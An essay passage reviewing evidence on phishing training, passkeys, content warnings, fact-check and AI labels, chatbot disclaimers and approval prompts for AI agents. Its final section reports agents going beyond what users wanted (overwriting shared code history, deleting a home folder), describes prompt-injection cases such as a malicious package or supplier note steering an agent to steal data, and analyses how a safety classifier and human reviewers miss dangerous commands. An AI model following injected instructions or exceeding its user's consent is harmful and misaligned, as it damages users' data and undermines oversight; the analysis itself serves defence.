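| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If an organisation sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, its click rate would fall by about 29 points even if its staff had learned nothing.

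The annual course made no measurable difference. Employees took it at different times of year, and those who had finished it recently clicked no less often than others, including people whose last course was more than a year old. Every employee had to take the course, so the trial can't show what would happen without one. But earlier studies found that knowledge from such courses fades within months, so if the course worked, people who had just taken it should have clicked less.

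Embedded training reached few people at a time and often missed employees who would click the next month. Only those who clicked saw the training, and a typical email fooled about 10% of its recipients. Over the eight months, though, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven attacks fell for the eighth.

Most people who reached a training page left it quickly. More than half of the visits lasted ten seconds or less, and more than three-quarters lasted less than a minute. People pressed the button confirming completion in only 24% of cases. Software that blocks scripts may have made some visits look shorter than they were.

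Employees who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than employees who had been shown an exercise but never finished one. This doesn't show that requiring everyone to finish would help, because employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a page of text gained no such advantage, as they might have if carefulness were the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out carefulness, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the text only meant reaching the button at the bottom. The exercise may therefore have been better at separating careful people from the rest. To find out whether carefulness explains the advantage, an employer would have to require a random half of its staff to finish the exercise.

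Ho and colleagues summarise a smaller 2024 study by Lain and other colleagues, in which embedded training slightly reduced clicks, but so did an email that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. Making the training mandatory or rewarding people for it had no added effect. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists, which a ten-second visit to a training page can also do.

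### Newer results, including a contrary one

Rozema and Davis's poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), shown at Purdue University, described early results from a trial at a US financial technology company, covering about 4,000 employees. Those who had watched lectures and done an interactive exercise reported simulated attacks 37% more often than untrained employees did. This advantage mostly disappeared in the full trial of 12,511 employees, which the same researchers published as *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025).

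| Training | Employees | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercise | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but the control group was small because the company had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons. By my calculation, the true effect of training could be anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of 3.5. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the 1.7-point benefit at UC San Diego Health.

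The trial also found weak evidence that training may help with harder lures. The researchers graded each email on the Phish Scale, a US government measure based on how many visible flaws an email has and how well it fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training seemed to work about 9 points better on hard emails than on easy ones, where it may have increased clicks. This pattern depends on 462 untrained people split across three levels of difficulty, so another trial needs to confirm it. If confirmed, the pattern would matter because hard emails are the most likely to get past a filter.

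*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated attacks on 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one lure, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Most of that gap existed because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

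Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The increase almost vanished when the page combined instructions for reporting suspicious emails with either an emotional appeal or a rule of thumb. But each page went with only one lure, so the lures may explain part of the difference.

The best result for training comes from a group of 20 European companies with more than 1,300 employees. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) reports that successful attacks halved within six months. Employees who fell for a simulated attack had to complete a short course before returning to work, which addresses the complaint that nobody reads the training page.

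But all the companies' employees took part in the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. One lure also fooled 36% of its recipients, while two fooled nobody. The employees may have learned a great deal, or they may have received emails that were easier to spot or become used to the monthly tests. The choice of lure strongly affected clicks at UC San Diego Health, so I would give this result much less weight than the randomised trials.

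### When one click is enough

Even a real reduction in clicks may not keep an attacker out. If n employees receive an email and each has a probability p of clicking, then

chance that at least one clicks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that a lure fools 10% of untrained staff and that training lowers this to 8.3%, the improvement found at UC San Diego Health.

| Employees who receive the email | At least one click at 10% | At least one click at 8.3% |
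|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.98% |

With 100 recipients, training reduces the expected number of clicks from 10 to 8.3 but barely changes the chance that someone clicks. To have an even chance of no clicks, the company would need a click rate of about 0.7%. Even the least convincing lure at UC San Diego Health had a higher click rate than that.

The formula assumes that employees decide independently, but a warning from one colleague could stop several clicks at once. A click is also only a step towards a break-in. In Lain's trial, employees did something dangerous after about 73% of clicks, or 4.1% of all the emails. At that rate, the formula still gives a 98.5% chance that at least one of 100 employees does something dangerous.

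The average click rate is a reasonable measure when each victim suffers a separate loss. If phishing emptied employees' own bank accounts, a fall from 10% to 8.3% would spare one victim in six. But if the first stolen password lets the attacker into the company's network, further victims make little difference, so the average is a poor measure.

Rozema and Davis warn that a company can meet a target click rate of about 2% by sending its staff test emails that are easy to spot. Even if real attacks fooled only 2% of employees, a phishing email sent to 100 of them would have an 87% chance of getting at least one click.

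### Employees as an alarm

The same arithmetic can help the defenders. If each of 100 employees has a 10% chance of reporting an email, the chance of at least one report is also 99.997%. The security team can then delete the email from everyone else's inbox and block the link. For this, a company needs only a few employees to be alert and report the email quickly. This is the best argument for keeping staff involved in phishing defence.

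Lain and colleagues tested the idea by adding a report button to the company's email program. About 10% of the reports of simulated attacks arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, and that at least one would very likely arrive within five minutes. The second estimate may be slightly optimistic, because if each report has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25.

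Employees kept reporting suspected phishing throughout the 15 months, with no sign of fatigue. Those who were told when they had correctly reported an attack went on to report more. In the last five months, the reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails.

About 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. The false alarms did little harm because an automatic system checked the reports first and left only about one and a half emails a day for the company's specialists. Employees could therefore report an email on weaker suspicion than they would need to refuse to pay a supplier.

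Still, someone has to report the attack before someone else falls for it. In the fintech trial, Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 lures that had received both. The report came first for nine, typically by about half an hour, and the click came first for the other eight. Training made no significant difference here, although 17 lures are too few to rule one out. Ho and colleagues didn't measure reporting, so their trial could have missed a benefit of this kind.

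### What AI-written phishing changes

Personalised phishing, or *spear phishing*, used to require someone to research each victim. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool that did the research and wrote the emails by itself. Its emails fooled 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for the control emails. With 101 participants split among four groups, the experiment can show that personalised emails worked far better than the control emails, but not that the AI and the experts were equally good.

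In a much larger trial, the AI's phishing emails were much less effective than a human writer's. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 people at a German university, a week after telling them to expect a phishing exercise (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
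| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

Having the AI write a generic email did not raise the click rate, but having it personalise the email more than doubled the rate. That gap may partly reflect differences between the recipients. Only people with personal information online could receive a personalised email, and when the researchers sent generic emails to small samples of these people, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked. The figure for human personalisation comes from one experienced researcher who wrote to 100 people.

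The AI's main advantage was cost. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about half an hour for every click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, and all 3,310 cost about $150, or 45 cents per click. An attacker who could not research thousands of employees by hand can now send each of them a personalised email. The team ran freely available models on its own computers and made little attempt to optimise the attack, so a determined attacker with a stronger model would probably do better.

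AI-written phishing weakens both training and reporting. Courses teach people to look for clumsy wording and other visible mistakes, which AI can avoid. Rozema and Davis question whether the Phish Scale, which counts such flaws, will remain useful. Reporting works best when many employees receive the same message, because the security team can then use one report to find all the copies. If every employee gets a different email, the team has to connect them by other features, such as a shared web address. If only one employee gets an email, no colleague can report it.

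### Logins that employees can't give away

Another approach is to make stolen passwords useless or do without passwords altogether. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would get more for their money from technical measures such as physical security keys and password managers than from training. A password manager fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, so it leaves the login form blank on a convincing copy of the company's page at a slightly different address. The employee can still look up the password and type it in, so the protection depends partly on their noticing that something is wrong.

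A *passkey* closes that gap. When an employee sets one up, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in the employee's password manager. To log in, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it with the private key, usually after the employee uses a fingerprint or PIN. The browser allows this only for the web address where the employee created the passkey. On a fake page, the device has no matching passkey to use, even if the page has fooled the employee.

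In the safety engineers' ranking, this designs the hazard out, at least for stolen passwords. Nobody has to spot the fake address, so it no longer matters whether 10% or 8.3% of employees would have missed it. But if the company still accepts a password as a backup, an attacker can ask for that instead. An attacker may also trick the help desk into resetting the account.

Passkeys don't protect against phishing that works without the attacker logging in, such as getting an employee to open a harmful attachment or pay a fake invoice. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the German university trial, recommends assuming that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and limiting the damage in advance. A stolen account is less useful to an attacker if it can't approve large payments alone or reach files the employee doesn't need.

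## Content warnings and disclaimers

A passkey protects an employee even if they don't notice that a login page is fake. Online platforms and chatbot makers often add a notice because they have no comparable safeguard for material that may be legal, valuable to some readers, or impossible to check in advance.

A warning about distressing material lets readers look away or prepare. A label on a false or AI-made post is meant to make them believe the post less. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is meant to make them check its answers, which takes the most work because the notice doesn't identify the wrong ones.

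### Warnings about distressing material

A *trigger warning* alerts people to material that may bring back memories of a bad experience. Slate magazine called 2013 the "year of the trigger warning", but the first experiment on whether the warnings work did not appear until 2018, according to Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies with more than 7,000 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations and come from the 2022 preprint, which Life in Mind summarises under the same title. The study counts come from *Caution*, by the Association for Psychological Science.

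| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding it | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding it | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The only clear effect of the warnings was to make people more anxious beforehand. A difference of 0.43 means that a typical person who had seen a warning was more anxious than about two-thirds of the people who hadn't. The extra anxiety didn't seem to help people brace themselves, because they were just as distressed afterwards. The interval for distress is narrow enough that a large benefit is unlikely. The results on avoidance are less clear, and in some circumstances warnings made people more likely to look.

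One possible reason is that people don't know what to do with a warning. An article the meta-analysts wrote for Heterodox Academy describes a study in which participants reported what came to mind when they saw a warning related to their own worst experience. Most didn't mention any useful way of coping.

People don't seem to avoid much of what they are warned about in daily life either. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning looked at the material anyway, citing curiosity. That figure alone doesn't prove much, because most of them may have been right to carry on, as with doctors who override drug alerts, and the diaries can't show what they would have done without a warning. More worryingly, people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress,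 anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the material than anyone else.

Students expect warnings to have a much bigger effect. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead other people to avoid it.

More detailed wording may help a little. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence. Some first read a detailed warning that described the violence and the reactions it might cause, others read only that the film might be distressing, and the rest saw an ordinary age restriction. Anxiety was similar in all three groups, but over the next three days, those who had read the vague warning had significantly more unwanted memories of the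 film than those who had read the detailed one.

*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), which reports that experiment, concludes from two studies that warnings are most beneficial when they specify both the content and the likely reactions. This seems to overstate the benefit, because the group with only an age restriction had no surge of unwanted memories. The experiment gives a reason to avoid vague warnings but little reason to think a detailed warning is better than none. The meta-analysis found little difference between vague and specific warnings in the earlier studies.

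### Whether the choice is worth having anyway

Defenders of trigger warnings reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. In *Contra Khalid*, Schantz (2023), a medical student, argues that warnings were never meant to reduce distress, and that it is natural to feel anxious on learning that a hard conversation is coming. He compares a warning to a doctor telling a patient that the next questions may be uncomfortable and can wait. On this view, a warning shows respect for what people have been through and lets them decide whether to go ahead.

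Researchers have tested whether people feel that respect, and the results so far are discouraging. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 738 American students videos of instructors giving a short lecture on trauma. Some instructors began with a trigger warning, some announced that the classroom was a safe space, some did both and some did neither. The trigger warnings had no overall effect on how students saw the instructors, while the safe-space announcement made the instructors seem more caring and trustworthy. In Willems's experiment, people in all three groups reported feeling highly respected, including the group that saw only an age restriction, so that feeling can't be attributed to the trigger warnings.

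The argument that warnings give people a choice is stronger. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning*, interviewed 15 social media users, who were generally positive about warnings. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, one person described scrolling past self-harm posts to avoid a setback. Warnings could easily help a few people like this and still have an average effect near zero.

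Some people use content warnings mainly for reasons other than avoiding distress. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* notes that for some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, seeing the name or image of someone who has died can violate a strongly held cultural prohibition. A warning that lets these viewers switch off in time has fully served its purpose. A platform can therefore justify warnings as information for people who want it, but it has much less reason to count them as protection for vulnerable users, most of whom will probably look despite the warning.

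### Labels from fact-checkers

Warning labels on false posts have worked much better. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. The labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

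These are relative reductions. If 30% of people would have shared a false post, a cut of 24.7% still leaves about 23% who would.

Researchers had worried that labels might strengthen belief in the labelled claims among people who resent fact-checkers. MIT Sloan reports that Rand and Martel found no sign of this, even among participants who were least trusting and farthest to the political right. The labels may have made people think harder about a headline, or people may have been reluctant to be seen endorsing something marked false. That reluctance would reduce sharing without necessarily changing what anyone believes.

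A reader who sees a fact-check label has an easier job than an employee looking for phishing. The fact-checker has already identified the post as false, and the reader only has to accept the verdict. However, debunking a falsehood takes much longer than writing one, and fact-checkers can only label what they have had time to check.

### How unlabelled falsehoods gain credibility

When only some false posts carry warnings, readers may assume that posts without warnings have passed a check, and so find them more credible. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect and measured it in two experiments.

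In one study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a small "Disputed" notice on six of the 12 false headlines. The notice made those six less believable, but it also made the unlabelled headlines more believable, by about a third as much. When the researchers asked some of the participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

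In the second experiment, 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content chose which headlines they would consider sharing. With no stamps, they chose 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a red "FALSE" stamp, they chose 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Even among false headlines that suited the participant's own politics, stamps cut the proportion chosen from 33.7% to 16.7%.

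Whether labelling does more good than harm depends on *coverage*, the share of false headlines that get a label. If coverage is q, and people respond as they did in this experiment, then

false headlines shared = q × 16.1% + (1 − q) × 36.2%

| Coverage | False headlines people would share |
|---|---|
| No labels at all | 29.8% |
| 75% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 26.2% |
| 32% | 29.8% |
| 10% | 34.2% |

At 75% coverage, labels cut the sharing of falsehoods by nearly a third. At 32%, they make no net difference, and below that people share more falsehoods than they would with no labels. Martel and Rand's figures come from experiments with high coverage, so they apply to the favourable end of this range.

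The lower rows probably exaggerate the harm, because they assume that a missing label always means the same thing to readers. Pennycook's participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so they had good reason to trust an unlabelled one. Suppose that half of all headlines are true, that fact-checkers never make mistakes, and that they label every false headline they examine. If a reader thinks they examine a share a of all headlines, then

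chance that an unlabelled headline is true = 1 ÷ (2 − a)

Without any labels, a reader would be 50% confident in a headline. When fact-checkers label the false headlines they find, a reader who thinks they examine 75% of headlines should be 80% confident in an unlabelled one, but only 53% confident if the share examined is thought to be 10%.

Suppose fact-checkers examine only 10% of headlines. Readers who know this will disbelieve the labelled tenth of false headlines and be 53% confident in the others, so the labels help slightly, leaving their average confidence in a falsehood at about 47%. Readers who wrongly assume that 75% are checked will be 80% confident in nine-tenths of the falsehoods, for an average of 72%. In this simple model, low coverage does harm only when readers overestimate it. A platform could therefore reduce the harm by showing how little it has checked, although real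 readers may not reason this carefully. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

Pennycook and colleagues found a more dependable solution. In another version of the experiment, they also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", which made it obvious that nobody had checked the rest. People were then less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headlines were stamped. But this requires fact-checkers to confirm true stories, which leaves them less time to find false ones.

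### Labels on AI-made content

An AI label identifies who or what produced content, and AI-made content can be true, but readers seem to judge content as less accurate when it has the label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this effect in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults. The drop in perceived accuracy didn't differ significantly between one-sided and balanced content, and the label had few wider effects.

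This penalty also applies when accuracy isn't in question. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful if they believed an AI had made them. It also cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it.

In signal detection terms, an AI label mostly makes readers' criterion for believing a post stricter. It improves their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true posts from false ones, only to the extent that AI-made posts are false more often than other posts. Readers who discount everything with an AI label will reject accurate summaries along with invented ones. Someone who writes lies by hand will get no label, and readers may find them more credible because of that.

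*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that an AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also notes that most such experiments can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of AI authorship itself, because all their items have the same true source.

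The most relevant test is whether scepticism about AI protects people from a particular AI-made falsehood. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review a study by Spearing and colleagues in which measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

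### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

A more basic problem with the standard chatbot disclaimer is that it appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At best it could persuade people to check more answers overall, and they will probably stop noticing it because it is always there.

Kıyak and colleagues tested the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes on medical students who were using it to work out diagnoses. Students who saw the warning took ChatGPT's advice as readily as students who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

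The evidence is limited. All 18 studies in their main table measured whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people checked its answers. Measuring reliance is an imperfect substitute for measuring checking, since a user can reject an answer without looking anything up, or look it up and still miss the mistake. Studies of real company chatbots are also rare.

Even a disclaimer that reduced trust might not improve people's decisions. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Reducing everyone's trust equally would therefore prevent some errors and cause others, much as reviewers who distrust a machine's recommendations reject good ones as well as bad ones.

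More specific cues have worked better. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it seem complete. In a three-task study by Cabrera and colleagues, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail.

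Expressions of uncertainty can also help if the chatbot uses them for the answers that are likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested an AI search engine on medical questions and found that people agreed with it less, and answered more accurately, when its replies began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal wording had a weaker effect.

A warning shown only on doubtful answers is much more useful than one shown on every answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and each answer takes two minutes to check. A user who checks everything spends 40 minutes for each error found, so few people will bother. Suppose the chatbot instead flags 20% of its answers as doubtful, and these contain 60% of its errors. Then 15% of the flagged answers are wrong, and a user who checks only flagged answers spends about 13 minutes per error found.

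The other 40% of the errors are in answers the chatbot gave without expressing doubt, and finding each one would take 80 minutes. Users have good reason to skim these answers, as they do with emails that a filter has passed, so most of these errors will get through. Users infer that an answer without a warning is more likely to be correct, as readers do with a false headline that has no label.

The notices that reliably change behaviour identify a particular item and give the reader something easy to do, such as following a link to a source or not sharing a post. The same may be true of warnings about distressing material. Zhang and colleagues cite research on videos with flashing lights, which can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Warnings that specified the scenes and their timing were more helpful than general alerts, presumably because a viewer who knows when the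 flashes start can look away.

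## Approval prompts for AI agents

A permission prompt ought to work better than a chatbot's disclaimer because it concerns one particular action, which the agent can't take until the user answers. But an agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly all of the requests are harmless, and approving one takes a single keypress.

### How a command reaches the user

An agent works in a loop. The AI model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a shell command, and the program around the model decides whether to carry it out. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. A session can run to hundreds of rounds, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

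Before each action, the program checks a list of rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt. Claude Code's Manual mode also brings up a prompt for most actions that no rule covers.

When a user answers a prompt by allowing similar actions from then on, this creates a new allow rule, and these rules build up. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace one word in a file, and Codex displayed a long shell command with a choice of answers that included "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Sed is a text-editing program, and "-i" makes it overwrite the original file. A user who chose that answer to get one word changed would also let the agent rewrite other files later without asking.

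Most of these rules match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a line of Python. A rule that allows every Python command lets the agent do whatever the user's account can do.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see into or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permission settings covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

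An approval prompt may be the user's only chance to stop a prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in something it has read.

### What the approval rates show

In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode*, 2026). Anthropic explained that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts anyway, and warned of approval fatigue. By August, it put the acceptance rate at 97%.

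A high approval rate, like a high rate of doctors overriding drug alerts, proves little by itself. Comparing it with how users respond to plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. The comparison isn't exact, since a user may reject a plan only to get a better one, but it shows that users don't approve everything Claude Code puts in front of them. Users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, but they have to judge whether a shell command is safe, which is harder.

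Many users had also stopped seeing prompts for the riskiest commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts.

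The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users had not silenced, and excludes the actions they approved in advance without seeing them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often people miss a real danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its classifier's decisions on the same commands.

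The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
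| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks, and stopping a command if either objected, would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the two together would have caught

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) = 90.5%

Even a difference of about one percentage point matters to anyone who wants to put a person behind the classifier. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught only six, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so the holes in the two layers of defence tended to line up, as in James Reason's Swiss cheese model.

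The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is a rough measure of how much care people lose over a series of prompts, which Mackworth's clock test could not measure. Part of the drop could be because testers who got through 50 prompts were working faster than the rest from the start. The result also can't separate habituation from a reasonable expectation that the next prompt will be as harmless as the last 50.

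A hit rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, which is how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general. Their sensitivity would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. People who can hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones and are very reluctant to refuse would produce these figures, but a group in which many testers never read the prompts would produce similar ones.

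The experiment has two main limits. The testers worked in a test environment that contained none of their own code, so they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may check more carefully. Anthropic also built the classifier it compared with people, and it sells a product that can do more work when it doesn't have to stop and ask. I would still expect an independent experiment to favour the classifier, because a gap of 75 percentage points leaves a lot of room for error, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to other settings.

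Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people may give an agent different work when they plan to approve each step. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages also aren't rates of harm across all sessions.

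### The classifier becomes the default

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends those broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The classifier reviews most of the remaining actions.

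The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Instructions hidden in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't influence its verdict by arguing that a command is safe. A quick first pass, which Anthropic set to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. A slower second pass, which rechecks only the flagged actions, brought the false-alarm rate down to 0.4%.

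The second pass also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the full system missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The collection also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

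In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then overwrote the code's shared history. Only the user knows whether the request covered that, which is the best remaining reason to ask a person. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

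The published results on prompt injection are better. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without permission checks, so the test can't show how much the classifier added.

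The software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He described an attack that he didn't think any version of auto mode would prevent. A malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so a person reading the approval prompt would probably approve it too.

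Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the default would extend the following week to most Claude apps on those plans. In its current documentation, Anthropic lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for Claude Code on every plan in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations that have set up Claude Code for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode instead.

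Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Despite the 13.6% catch rate, this advice makes sense if a person examining one important change does much better than a tester who meets one bad command in a stream of routine ones. That is plausible, because the user knows in advance that the decision matters, but the experiment didn't test it.

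### Questions the user can't answer

People don't look at approval prompts carefully, and even a careful reader would misjudge some of them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Actual harm was described in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses that researchers and users had found.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, actions ran on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't describe what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The reports show ways that prompts fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely file a report about harm that a prompt prevented.

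An approval prompt shows the user a command, but the user needs to know what it will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Similarly, if a project relies on a malicious package, an ordinary build command can also read the private key that logs the user in to other computers.

Even a short command with nothing hidden can mislead. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell, an unquoted "~" stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder. To catch the mistake, a user would have had to know that rule and think of it before approving the command.

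Reading an approval prompt more carefully doesn't help when the harmful and harmless versions of a command look identical. The user's sensitivity, or ability to tell them apart, is then zero, so refusing more often blocks more harmful commands only by blocking more harmless ones too.

A prompt can also be unanswerable because the harm lies in a sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into report.csv. Later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who remembers what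 went into the file several steps earlier can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

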